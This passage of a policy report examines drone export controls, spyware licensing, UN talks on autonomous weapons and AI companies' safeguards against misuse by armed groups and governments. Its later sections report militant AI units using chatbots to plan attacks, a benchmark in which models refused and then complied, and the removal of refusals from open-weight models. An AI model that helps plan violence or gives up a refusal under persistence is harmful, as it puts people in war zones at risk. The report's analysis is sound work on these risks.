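The argument that cheap tools help rebels depends on rebels being able to buy them as early and as easily as governments. In Myanmar, the rebels were about two and a half years ahead of the army. But an army can buy openly and in bulk, so the rebels' advantage is likely to shrink once the army starts buying.

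Counter-moves cancel each other out only if nothing decisive happens in the meantime. Myanmar's army overtook the rebels in drone strikes, but it has still not retaken most of the towns it lost. A government could also benefit from an early advantage if it used new software to destroy a small rebel group in the group's first months, before the group could adapt.

Some AI software may reach both sides at almost the same time, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's oversight. A rebel commander with a laptop could start using one the same day, while an army might first need a budget, a contract and a ministry's approval. The army would probably have more intercepted calls, video and identity records to feed into the model, but the rebels would probably have more people in the villages who could tell them when its answers were wrong.

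## Export controls on drones and surveillance tools

Export controls, which require a company to get a licence from its own government before it ships certain goods abroad, partly determine how soon a government or a rebel group can get a new weapon. Many of the controls on drones and surveillance tools grew out of voluntary agreements among supplier countries. The controls are strictest on large aircraft that rebels can seldom use, and they hardly restrict the small drones that rebels fly. Several major suppliers either have not joined the agreements or sell anyway.

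### Missile rules for large drones

The main agreement on large drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States and six other countries set it up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. By its own account, the MTCR is an informal political understanding, not a treaty, and creates no legal obligations.

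Members agree on a list of goods and on guidelines for exporting them. Each member then applies these through its own laws and decides its own licences. The treatment of a complete drone depends mainly on how far it can fly and how much it can carry:

- Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should start from "a strong presumption to deny" the sale, whatever its purpose, and make exceptions only on "rare occasions".
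- Category II covers other drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. Members decide these sales case by case. The category also includes some shorter-range drones, such as those with spray tanks of more than 20 litres, which could spread chemical or biological agents. This clause could cover large farm drones.
- The regime does not control drones below both thresholds, as the US Commerce Department explains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

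Range here means the distance an aircraft can fly on its fuel, regardless of how far its operator's radio reaches. The Turkish TB2 can stay in the air for more than 20 hours, so even at 100 kilometres an hour it would cover more than 2,000 kilometres, which puts it in Category II.

| Drone | Range | Payload | Treatment under the MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar Akinci | 6,000 km | 1,500 kg | Category I, strong presumption of denial |
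| Bayraktar TB2 | At least 2,000 km, on the estimate above | About 150 kg | Category II, case by case |
| Typical small quadcopter or FPV drone | Tens of kilometres at most | A few kilograms at most | Not covered |

According to Janes's figures, the Turkish-made Akinci far exceeds both Category I thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime, of which Turkey is a member. Yet Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) reports that Mali, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia have Akincis, and satellite images showed two more in eastern Libya in August 2026. Turkey can sell them and remain a member because the regime allows Category I exports on rare occasions, and each government judges for itself which occasions qualify.

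### How the United States loosened the rules

Starting in 2017, the United States asked other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax the guidelines for some drones. In July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally began treating selected Category I drones that flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the change applied to aircraft such as the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The Biden administration kept the policy.

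In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the United States aimed to become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

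Supporters of the change think the old rule was out of date. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argues that many drones meet the Category I definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, argued that the limits were driving American partners to buy from China. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to loosen them later for conventionally armed missiles.

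For weak states, price may have mattered more than the rule. Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2023) puts a TB2 at about $5 million and a Reaper at about $20 million. A full package costs more. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training. The American decision may affect these wars more as a precedent. The Akinci's top speed is about 360 kilometres an hour, so Turkey could cite the 2020 interpretation to justify selling it.

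### The Wassenaar Arrangement and small drones

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, as the MTCR covers missiles. Its 42 members, including Turkey and Russia, agree on lists of controlled items and issue export licences under their own laws. Its threshold for drones is much lower than the MTCR's. The lists cover drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight for an hour or more, and those that can do so for 30 minutes to an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour.

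Many popular consumer drones still fall outside this threshold. The Mavic 3, made by the Chinese company DJI, can fly for up to 46 minutes, but DJI rates it for winds of only 12 metres a second, or 43.2 kilometres an hour. FPV drone batteries usually last well under half an hour. Tightening the threshold to cover the Mavic would also affect the surveyors, farmers and wedding photographers who use it.

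SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, concludes that the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar agreements cover only parts of the problem, and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

### Spyware and interception equipment

In 2012 and 2013, Wassenaar's members expanded their lists to include equipment for intercepting mobile phones, systems that plant and control spyware, and systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network.

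The European Union's dual-use regulation, which took effect in September 2021, goes beyond these lists. Its fifth article covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance" products, meaning those specially designed to monitor people covertly through information and telecommunication systems. It works in two ways:

1. If a national authority tells a company that a product may contribute to internal repression or to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, the company needs a licence to export it.
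2. If the company's own checks reveal such a use, it must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The regulation is binding law throughout the EU, but national authorities apply it, and not all of them are strict. Greece confirmed that it had licensed exports to Madagascar of Predator, spyware sold by a group of companies called Intellexa. In November 2022 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and its partners reported that a jet linked to Intellexa had carried surveillance equipment from the EU to Sudan's RSF, a paramilitary force that went to war with the army in April 2023. Licensing protects against repression only if officials check who will use the product, and armed groups can change sides after the sale.

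The United States has used export controls and sanctions against spyware companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods, software or technology. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa companies and their founder, Tal Dilian. The sanctions freeze their assets under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with them.

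Such pressure can change a company's behaviour. The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024. Egypt had used the Canadian company's network equipment to monitor and censor the internet. The department removed Sandvine that October, after the company committed to leaving non-democratic countries. But the pressure depends on politics in Washington, and in December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

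None of these measures would have stopped most of the camera networks that African governments have bought. The suppliers are Chinese, and China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the EU. Even a European company could argue that a street camera in plain view is not designed for covert surveillance. The controls therefore restrict spyware most and cameras least.

### Who sells the drones

Turkey is the largest seller of armed drones. CNAS (2024) data on transfers of military drones from 1995 to September 2023 show that the market changed quickly. Turkey, China and the United States sold armed drones 69 times from 2018, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier*. Turkey made 65% of those sales, China 26% and the United States 8%.

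| Supplier | Position in the MTCR | Armed drone transfers, 1995–2023 | Armed groups among its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Member | 47 | None in this count |
| China | Outside, but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines | 34 | None in this count |
| Iran | Outside | 8 | Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad |
| United Arab Emirates | Outside | No figure | Sudan's RSF, according to several researchers |

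The transfer counts are CNAS figures reported in JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*. According to Drone Wars UK, 24 countries have acquired their first armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones from Turkey since the start of 2021, and eight that already had armed MALE drones have also bought Turkish ones.

Which country leads in supplying drones to Africa depends on whether researchers count deals or aircraft. Allen (2025), in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, counts 32 Turkish agreements with African buyers, more than for any other supplier, and 28 of them date from 2021 or later. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) counts individual aircraft, including unarmed ones, and finds that China supplied 587 of the 1,959 drones that 34 African countries have acquired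 since 1980. More than half of the total arrived after 2019.

Turkey attaches no human rights conditions to its military sales in Africa, and China and Iran sell on similar terms, according to a policy brief by the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank. A senior Malian officer explained the appeal: "with Turkey, we have a speed we don't have elsewhere". China trades drones for natural resources, and sanctions have made drones an important source of income for Iran.

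In 2018 a UAE official told the Congressional Research Service that the country had no export policy on Category I drones because it neither made nor exported them, but press and expert reports say it does export them. It also passes on other countries' weapons. According to the Egmont Institute, the UAE is the RSF's main backer and has supplied it with Chinese one-way drones and Serbian quadcopters that drop mortar shells, allegedly through Chad and Libya.

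Resale weakens any control that applies only to the original seller. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025) that Egypt sent Turkish TB2s to Sudan's army, although Drone Wars UK found no evidence to corroborate an earlier press report of such a delivery. Under the MTCR guidelines, a seller of Category I drones should get the buyer's binding promise not to pass them on without permission. The TB2 is in Category II, where members need such promises only for goods that could contribute to delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

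### China's rules and the trade in parts

China makes most of the world's consumer drones and many of their parts, so its export rules matter more to rebels than any agreement among Western suppliers. From September 2023 it required licences to export certain drones and parts such as powerful engines, infrared cameras and long-range radio equipment. It also temporarily restricted exports of some consumer models.

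In September 2024 China revised these rules. It dropped the temporary limits on consumer models but banned companies from exporting any civilian drone if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use it for military purposes or terrorism. The new wording is stricter, and Schwartz and colleagues describe the revision as a strengthening, but in practice it replaced a test that customs officers could apply, the drone's model, with one that depends on what the seller knows.

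A shop in Shenzhen that sells ten quadcopters to a trading company seldom knows where they will end up. Rebels also need very few drones. Lyammouri and Milnes counted 245 incidents in the Sahel over almost three years, most involving one to three drones each, so the whole campaign may have needed only one or two thousand, even with spares and training aircraft.

Customs officials looking for those drones among ordinary imports face the same base-rate problem as armies looking for insurgents among civilians. Suppose a country imports 20,000 small drones a year and rebels are the real buyers of 200. If customs checks catch 90% of the rebels' drones and wrongly stop 5% of the others, officials will seize 180 drones from rebels and 990 from everyone else. Many officials would soon relax the checks, especially where importers can bribe them.

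Parts are even harder to police because a drone's motor or camera may also fit a toy or a security system. According to a United Nations report cited by the Egmont Institute, ISWAP has been importing spare parts commercially and assembling drones locally. Schwartz and colleagues describe an engineer with the Karenni rebels in eastern Myanmar who built drones in a cave with a 3-D printer, parts from Chinese commercial drones and advice from online chat rooms. Rebels can also download some AI models, which therefore do not pass through customs.

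China can still make small drones scarcer when it wants to. It did so for Myanmar's rebels while supplying the country's army, which also had military purposes. Whoever enforces a rule about buyers' intentions has considerable freedom to choose which buyers to suspect.

### Which side a control helps

Export controls that apply equally to every buyer can still favour one side in a civil war. Limits on MALE drones mainly restrain governments, because few rebels could afford or operate them without a foreign sponsor. Limits on quadcopters and parts mainly restrain rebels, because an army can pay more, buy through official channels or use other weapons.

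An example with invented numbers shows the second effect. Suppose new controls double the price of a $500 drone. A rebel group on a fixed budget could buy only half as many. An army that wants 1,000 drones would need another $500,000, a tenth of the price of one TB2, and would probably still buy all of them.

Arms embargoes sometimes openly favour one side. The UN Security Council relaxed its embargo on the Democratic Republic of Congo in December 2022, making it easier for the government to buy weapons while rebels remained under the ban. Chinese CH-4 armed drones arrived in the capital within months, and an apparent strike by one of them killed two commanders of the M23 rebels in January 2024. But the embargo put the rebels at a disadvantage only as long as other governments respected it. Neighbouring Rwanda helped M23, reportedly flying drone strikes in support of its offensive, and the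 rebels captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025.

The case for selling drones to weak governments starts with their success against rebels who fight in the open or try to seize towns. Allen credits American and Turkish strikes with helping Somalia's government retake territory from al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate, but adds that militants responded by spreading out and returning to hit-and-run attacks where government troops could not hold the ground. Supporters of sales also argue that Turkey and China will sell anyway, and that a Western government that refuses loses its chance to train the crews and influence how they strike.

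The argument that buyers refused by one seller will turn to another is strong for aircraft, since the figures show several willing sellers. It is weaker for the conduct of the war, because no study has shown that the seller's advice leads buyers of American or European drones to kill fewer civilians. Precision also depends on knowing whom to hit, and weak states lack this information. A supplier could instead offer unarmed surveillance drones and help with analysis, but the MTCR guidelines apply to armed and unarmed drones alike, so they do not favor the less dangerous sale.

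The main argument against selling drones is that they kill civilians, as mistaken strikes in Mali, Nigeria and Ethiopia have done. The Egmont Institute adds that drones make it easier for leaders to order a strike, because no pilot is at risk. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate. They present this as arguable, and it is hard to check because the government might have refused to talk anyway. If they are right, a sale meant to end a war quickly could prolong it.

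The balance of these arguments depends on the buyer. A sale is easiest to defend under the conditions that Kurtz, Lacher and Tull describe, because in open country drone operators are also less likely to mistake bystanders for a rebel column.

### Monitoring and conditional sales

End-use monitoring means that the seller checks, after delivery, that the buyer still has the weapons and uses them for the agreed purpose. The United States does more of this than most suppliers. American law limits what buyers may do with American weapons and forbids them to pass the weapons on without permission. The State and Commerce Departments check on exported drones, and some military models come with extra rules on storage and record-keeping. Buyers of Category I drones must also regularly consult Washington about how they use them.

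Checking that a drone is still in its hangar is much easier than checking whom it killed. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the State Department could not show it had investigated any possible misuse of US equipment by Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose air war in Yemen had killed many civilians. Inspections for theft would still be useful in the Sahel, where retreating troops left drone control equipment behind at Kidal.

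A supplier that wanted to reduce civilian deaths could attach conditions to the supplies a buyer needs after the first delivery, such as missiles. Mali's recorded drone strikes in the year to September 2024 would have used about 100 missiles, assuming two a strike. Turkey could deliver missiles in small batches and ask for the video and an investigation of each disputed strike before sending more. An army could switch to Chinese drones, but it would need new aircraft and, as Allen notes of the TB2, months of training. This leverage is an inference from how the weapons work, and there is no record of Turkey using it this way.

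Coşkun (2022), in *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports*, urged Turkey to balance its sales with careful adherence to international norms on arms exports. Crisis Group warned that Turkish sales could escalate conflicts and damage Turkey's reputation. These are reasons for Turkey to tighten its export controls on its own, but customers buy from it partly because it sells quickly and without conditions, so it would risk losing sales to China.

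A common standard would remove that risk. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty forbids its members to sell weapons they know the buyer will use for atrocities, and requires them to assess the risk of serious abuses before other sales. China joined in 2020, but Turkey and the UAE had signed and not ratified it by 2025. The Egmont Institute calls the treaty wholly inadequate for the fast, informal drone market.

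Schwartz and colleagues propose a separate agreement among all the main exporters to limit drone transfers to countries in civil war, starting with commercial drones. They expected the United States to support it because the MTCR restricted American sellers more than Chinese ones. Six months after they wrote, the United States loosened its restrictions, which removed much of that incentive. If exporters agreed on commercial drones but never on larger ones, the treaty would disarm rebels and leave governments with their MALE drones.

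### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to start drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. According to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference decides by consensus.

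Countries have not decided whether rules on autonomous weapons will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

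GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft from the previous December, gives the best indication of what the rules might cover. It defines these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It would ban those that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over the rest, for example by limiting where, for how long and against which targets they operate.

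Few of the weapons in today's civil wars seem to meet this definition. People fly the FPV drones used in the Sahel and Myanmar. A drone that steers itself over the last stretch to a truck its pilot picked would probably not meet the definition either, because a person chose the target. A drone that searched an area and attacked any truck it recognised would meet it. Targeting software such as Israel's Habsora and Lavender would not be covered as long as an officer approved each strike, however hastily. The draft asks states to guard against excessive trust in machines, but only for weapons that meet the definition.

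Only some of the draft rules would apply to rebels. The laws of war already bind every party to a civil war, and the draft repeats that they impose duties on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals". Its bans on using certain autonomous weapons would therefore cover a group like JNIM. But its limits on making, acquiring and transferring them mention only states, as do its requirements to test weapons, review their legality and train operators.

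Enforcing the bans against rebels would fall first to the government they are fighting, which often cannot arrest them. International courts can sometimes prosecute rebels. The International Criminal Court has convicted two men linked to Ansar Dine, a jihadist group that later helped to form JNIM, over crimes in Timbuktu in 2012–13. The limits on transfers would be more useful against rebels with a foreign sponsor, because a state that gave them a banned weapon would itself break the rules. These limits would not stop a group from buying a commercial drone and adding downloaded targeting software.

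## Safeguards against misuse of AI models

Export rules cannot stop a rebel from opening a chatbot in a web browser, but the company that runs the chatbot can intervene because every question passes through its servers. AI companies refuse some requests, close some accounts and write limits into their contracts with governments. These safeguards probably deter people working alone, but they have been less effective against an armed group whose members had training and paid accounts. They also do not apply to AI software that runs on the group's own computer. Governments have more ways around the safeguards because they can buy access through contractors and put pressure on the company.

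### What militants have done with AI

Propaganda is the easiest use to document because copies remain online. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Islamic State's Afghan branch made news bulletins with artificial presenters after an attack in Moscow in March 2024, and it has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. Militants also use language models for translation and transcription. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from a counter-terrorism centre at West Point, quotes a judgement that such efforts have been "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". Only 13% of people in Chad used the internet in 2025, so few villagers there are likely to see such a bulletin.

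In February 2026 Alexandre Zouev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, told the Security Council that terrorist groups were using AI more, particularly to radicalise and recruit people (UN News, 2026). In August another UN official told the Council that such groups were exploiting advances in AI (United Nations, 2026). These warnings are weak evidence of what fighters do in the field.

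Many researchers thought that militants were slow to use AI for anything beyond propaganda. As late as September 2025, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) tried to explain why adoption had been relatively slow. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge reached a different conclusion in July 2026 from 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions in north-eastern Nigeria, ISWAP and its rival JAS. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her study.

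Former members said that both factions had set up special AI units. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained ISWAP's commanders, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and review past operations. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions to the unit, which sent back answers. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people in a solar-powered room, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

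This arrangement lets a rebel group use AI where hardly anyone is online, since one room with a connection can serve a whole faction. The groups' secrecy may explain why earlier researchers missed this. They had relied mostly on online forums and messaging channels, where they could see propaganda but not a laptop in a forest camp.

The reliability of the interviews is harder to judge. Juelich told Al Jazeera that only about ten of the 27 people discussed AI. This is unsurprising if few fighters had access, but it means the details rest on about ten people's memories. One former commander boasted that there was "nothing we haven't received an answer on", although others said that the chatbots sometimes refused. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, which supports the study. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24's *How jihadist groups like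 Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported his own findings. AI companies could check some of the claims against their records, because the units had paid subscriptions.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) dates the latest AI use in the study to mid-2025, and both the models and their safeguards have changed since then.

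Al-Qaeda's affiliates may not follow the same path. *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026) argues that the two movements think about the technology differently, so the Nigerian interviews may not apply to JNIM in the Sahel.

Outside insurgencies, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI helped someone prepare terrorism or mass violence. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports research showing that such plots rose markedly during 2025. The figures do not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

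### What a small improvement is worth to an armed group

The sceptics and Juelich disagree less than their headlines suggest. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that AI makes existing activities more efficient without adding new abilities, and CSIS expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's interviewees mostly describe gains of this kind. Small gains in efficiency may not matter much to a lone attacker, but an insurgent group that attacks every week benefits from them each time.

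Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a simple formula for the harm from catastrophic terrorism, which also works for ordinary rebel attacks:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two terms. They are less sure about the third, because a large attack still takes materials, people and practice. Any increase depends on armed groups getting access to capable models.

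Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group attempts 100 attacks a year, 30% succeed, and each success kills five people, for an expected toll of 150 deaths. If AI raises attempts to 120 and the success rate to 36%, the expected toll rises to 216. Safeguards that halved both increases would leave 110 attempts and a 33% success rate, or about 182 deaths. Even these partial safeguards would prevent about 34 deaths a year, provided that the group could not get the same help elsewhere.

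### What governments have asked for

Companies' reports give the best view of what officials ask AI models to do. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, whose users wanted help with computer code and promotional text for a tool that would watch Western social media for calls to protest against China. The users claimed that the tool supplied reports to Chinese security services. In October 2025 the company reported banning more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when Uyghurs travelled.

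These requests were for office work, either drafting a proposal or fixing a program, and the surveillance itself would have run elsewhere. OpenAI's analysts thought the tool in the first case ran at least partly on Llama, an open-weight model that its maker, Meta, could not switch off.

A company reports only the accounts it catches and chooses to describe. Both cases concern China, which has its own AI industry and could have done the work without ChatGPT. Weak states may appear less often in these reports because they usually buy a finished system, such as the camera networks that African governments bought from Chinese suppliers. The supplier's engineers would then be the ones to ask for any help with the software.

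### The rules and the dispute with Washington

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited people from using its models to develop, obtain or use weapons, and required the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. Anthropic's policy prohibited weapon design and tracking people without their consent, but the company allowed exceptions for selected government customers, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. In February 2025, Google dropped its longstanding pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. All three companies restrict help with terrorism and its financing, according to a comparison of their policies in The Republic of Agora (2026).

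Companies enforce these rules in four ways. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use software and staff to find and close suspicious accounts. Some check who a customer is and where it operates before selling to it. Contracts with governments set limits on how the model may be used. These contracts matter most for armies, because they can allow uses that a company's public rules forbid.

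In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

Neither restriction would do much to protect civilians in a foreign civil war. The first covers people in the United States, and the second leaves out software that suggests targets to an officer, as Israel's systems in Gaza do. The department also had other suppliers. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Project Maven, the American targeting programme, already used Grok, made by Musk's company xAI.

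### How often models refuse

Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models almost 2,500 requests for help with terrorism. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. Around a third of all responses would have given an attacker real help beyond what a web search would easily find.

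Refusal rates varied widely between models. Two of the 27 were open-weight models with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without those two, the average refusal rate would be about 61%, assuming that every model received the same number of requests. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, refused most often. Models also refused requests about explosives much more often than requests for help with planning or staying hidden, which an armed group needs every day.

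The benchmark is a rough guide for several reasons. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), which describes it in more detail, reports that only four of the models were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through their developer's service. The 57% therefore mostly reflects open-weight models, while Juelich's interviewees mainly used companies' own chatbots. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up, so a user who kept asking would probably get more help than the figures suggest. On the other hand, the graders judged only text, and someone without materials or experience may be unable to use an answer that looks useful. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in showing that companies need the testing it offers.

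How well refusals work depends on who is asking. They are less effective against Boko Haram's units, which had trainers to consult when a model refused and kept their access when they lost an account, than against a teenager with one account and no one to ask.

### What account monitoring can catch

Account monitoring can stop a user whom refusals have not stopped, because it covers a pattern of requests instead of a single one. But companies looking for militants face the same base-rate problem as armies. Suppose militants hold 1,000 of a service's 100 million accounts, and monitoring flags 90% of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 900 militant accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to militants.

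A wrongly closed account does far less damage than a wrongly aimed missile, so a company can act on a less reliable list than an army should. But wrongly closed accounts do the most harm in war zones, where doctors, journalists and aid workers have good reasons to ask about weapons, wounds and front lines. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) describes how members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, volunteer groups that organise local aid, use AI for some of their paperwork. Blocking whole countries or every question about fighting would take the tool away from them.

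These volunteers are already careful about what a company might see. One would not upload handwritten lists of people who receive aid. Another kept budgets and speakers' names out of the AI tool. A third hid or discarded his phone while working near the front, at a time when, he said, "having a phone was itself a crime". Monitoring requires the company to be able to read conversations, but people in danger have good reason not to leave a record of them.

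Someone must also decide how to respond to a warning. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a mass shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not do so.

An AI company that suspects a user of planning an attack has worse options in a civil war. Reporting a suspected rebel to the police may hand that person to a government that tortures prisoners, perhaps on the evidence of only a few typed questions. The company would be acting as an informer without local knowledge. Closing the account does less harm to a user suspected by mistake, but it leaves a real attacker free to continue elsewhere.

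### Software outside the companies' reach

All of these safeguards weaken as the user gets further from the company that made the model.

| How the user gets the software | Do refusals work? | Who can see misuse and cut off access? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own chatbot | Often, but not reliably | The company |
| A contractor's product built on a company's model | Depends on the contract | The company sees the contractor, and perhaps not the final user |
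| An open-weight model on a hosting firm's computers | Only if nobody has removed them | The hosting firm, if it checks |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | Only if nobody has removed them | Nobody |
| Image-recognition software on a drone | There is nothing to refuse | Nobody |

Open-weight models are the largest gap in these safeguards. Their makers cannot recall them, and free tools can remove their refusals. They are also plentiful. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, though many are presumably variants of the same few originals.

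The most capable open models are still difficult for a rebel group to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. A model with eight billion parameters needs about four gigabytes and runs on that laptop, but it knows less and makes more mistakes. Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that size is only a logistical obstacle, since a firm in a permissive country could run a large model with its refusals removed and sell access to anyone.

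Drone guidance does not need a language model, and software that picks out a vehicle in a camera image is much smaller than one. CSIS notes that terrorists could use off-the-shelf image-analysis software to find targets. No AI company would then receive a request it could refuse. The usage policies of OpenAI or Anthropic therefore have almost no effect on strikes by the rebels whose drones now threaten army posts in the Sahel, though the policies may affect planning and training.

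Governments can also get access to AI models through contractors. Anthropic's models reached American defence agencies partly through Palantir, a data company that builds software for armies. A weak state could hire a foreign firm to search its intercepted calls without dealing with the model's developer. The developer could require its customers to pass on its restrictions, but it could enforce them only if it knew who the final user was. If the contractor used an open-weight model, the developer would have no practical control. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

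### Refusing rebels and refusing governments

AI companies can recognise a harmful request from a rebel more easily than one from a government. A question about making a bomb is alarming whoever asks it, but a police force that wants to link an identity register to phone records can ask for the same database help that thousands of banks and hospitals need. Models that judge each message separately will refuse the bomb question and help with the database, even though the police may use the database to imprison more people than the bomb would kill.

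Companies also risk more by refusing a government than by refusing an insurgent group. A company that refuses Boko Haram is backed by laws against supporting terrorism and loses hardly any income. A company that refuses a government may lose a market and face retaliation, as Anthropic did in Washington. A company's home government has the most power over it. In June 2026 the American Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare, a journal on national security law. A government in Mali or Myanmar has no comparable power over an American company, but it can buy from another supplier.

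In practice, the safeguards on hosted models probably favour governments. Whether that is good depends on the government. Myanmar's rebels were fighting generals who had overthrown an elected government, so a rule that refused all rebels while serving all recognised states would have helped the generals.

Companies could let international bodies decide which groups to refuse, but those bodies' sanctions lists reflect politics as well as conduct. The UN Security Council's sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda also covered Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian group that led the offensive against Assad. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president. The Council removed Sharaa from the list in November 2025 and HTS in February 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026). A company that followed the list would have refused HTS throughout its campaign and for more than a year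 after it took power. The list also covers only people and groups tied to Islamic State or al-Qaeda, so it gives no guidance on most of Myanmar's rebels.

A rule about uses would avoid some of this. A company could refuse to help anyone, in uniform or not, choose people to kill or track a whole ethnic group, while allowing translation, medical advice and mine clearance for everyone. This fits the laws of war, which bind both sides. But many tasks can serve good or bad purposes. Translating intercepted calls may help an army avoid a wedding party or find a critic's hiding place, and the text would look the same in both cases. The rule would work best against the most obvious abuses, and with customers whose contracts let the company inspect what they do.

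Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, still decide what help their models give people in other countries' wars. Governments could set common rules instead. Chow reports growing calls for the United States and China to discuss misuse by armed groups in their talks on AI safety. The two governments could probably agree on rules against misuse by Islamic State, which neither supports. They are much less likely to agree on limits on government surveillance, since companies in both countries sell to police forces and armies.

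### Whether to restrict open weights

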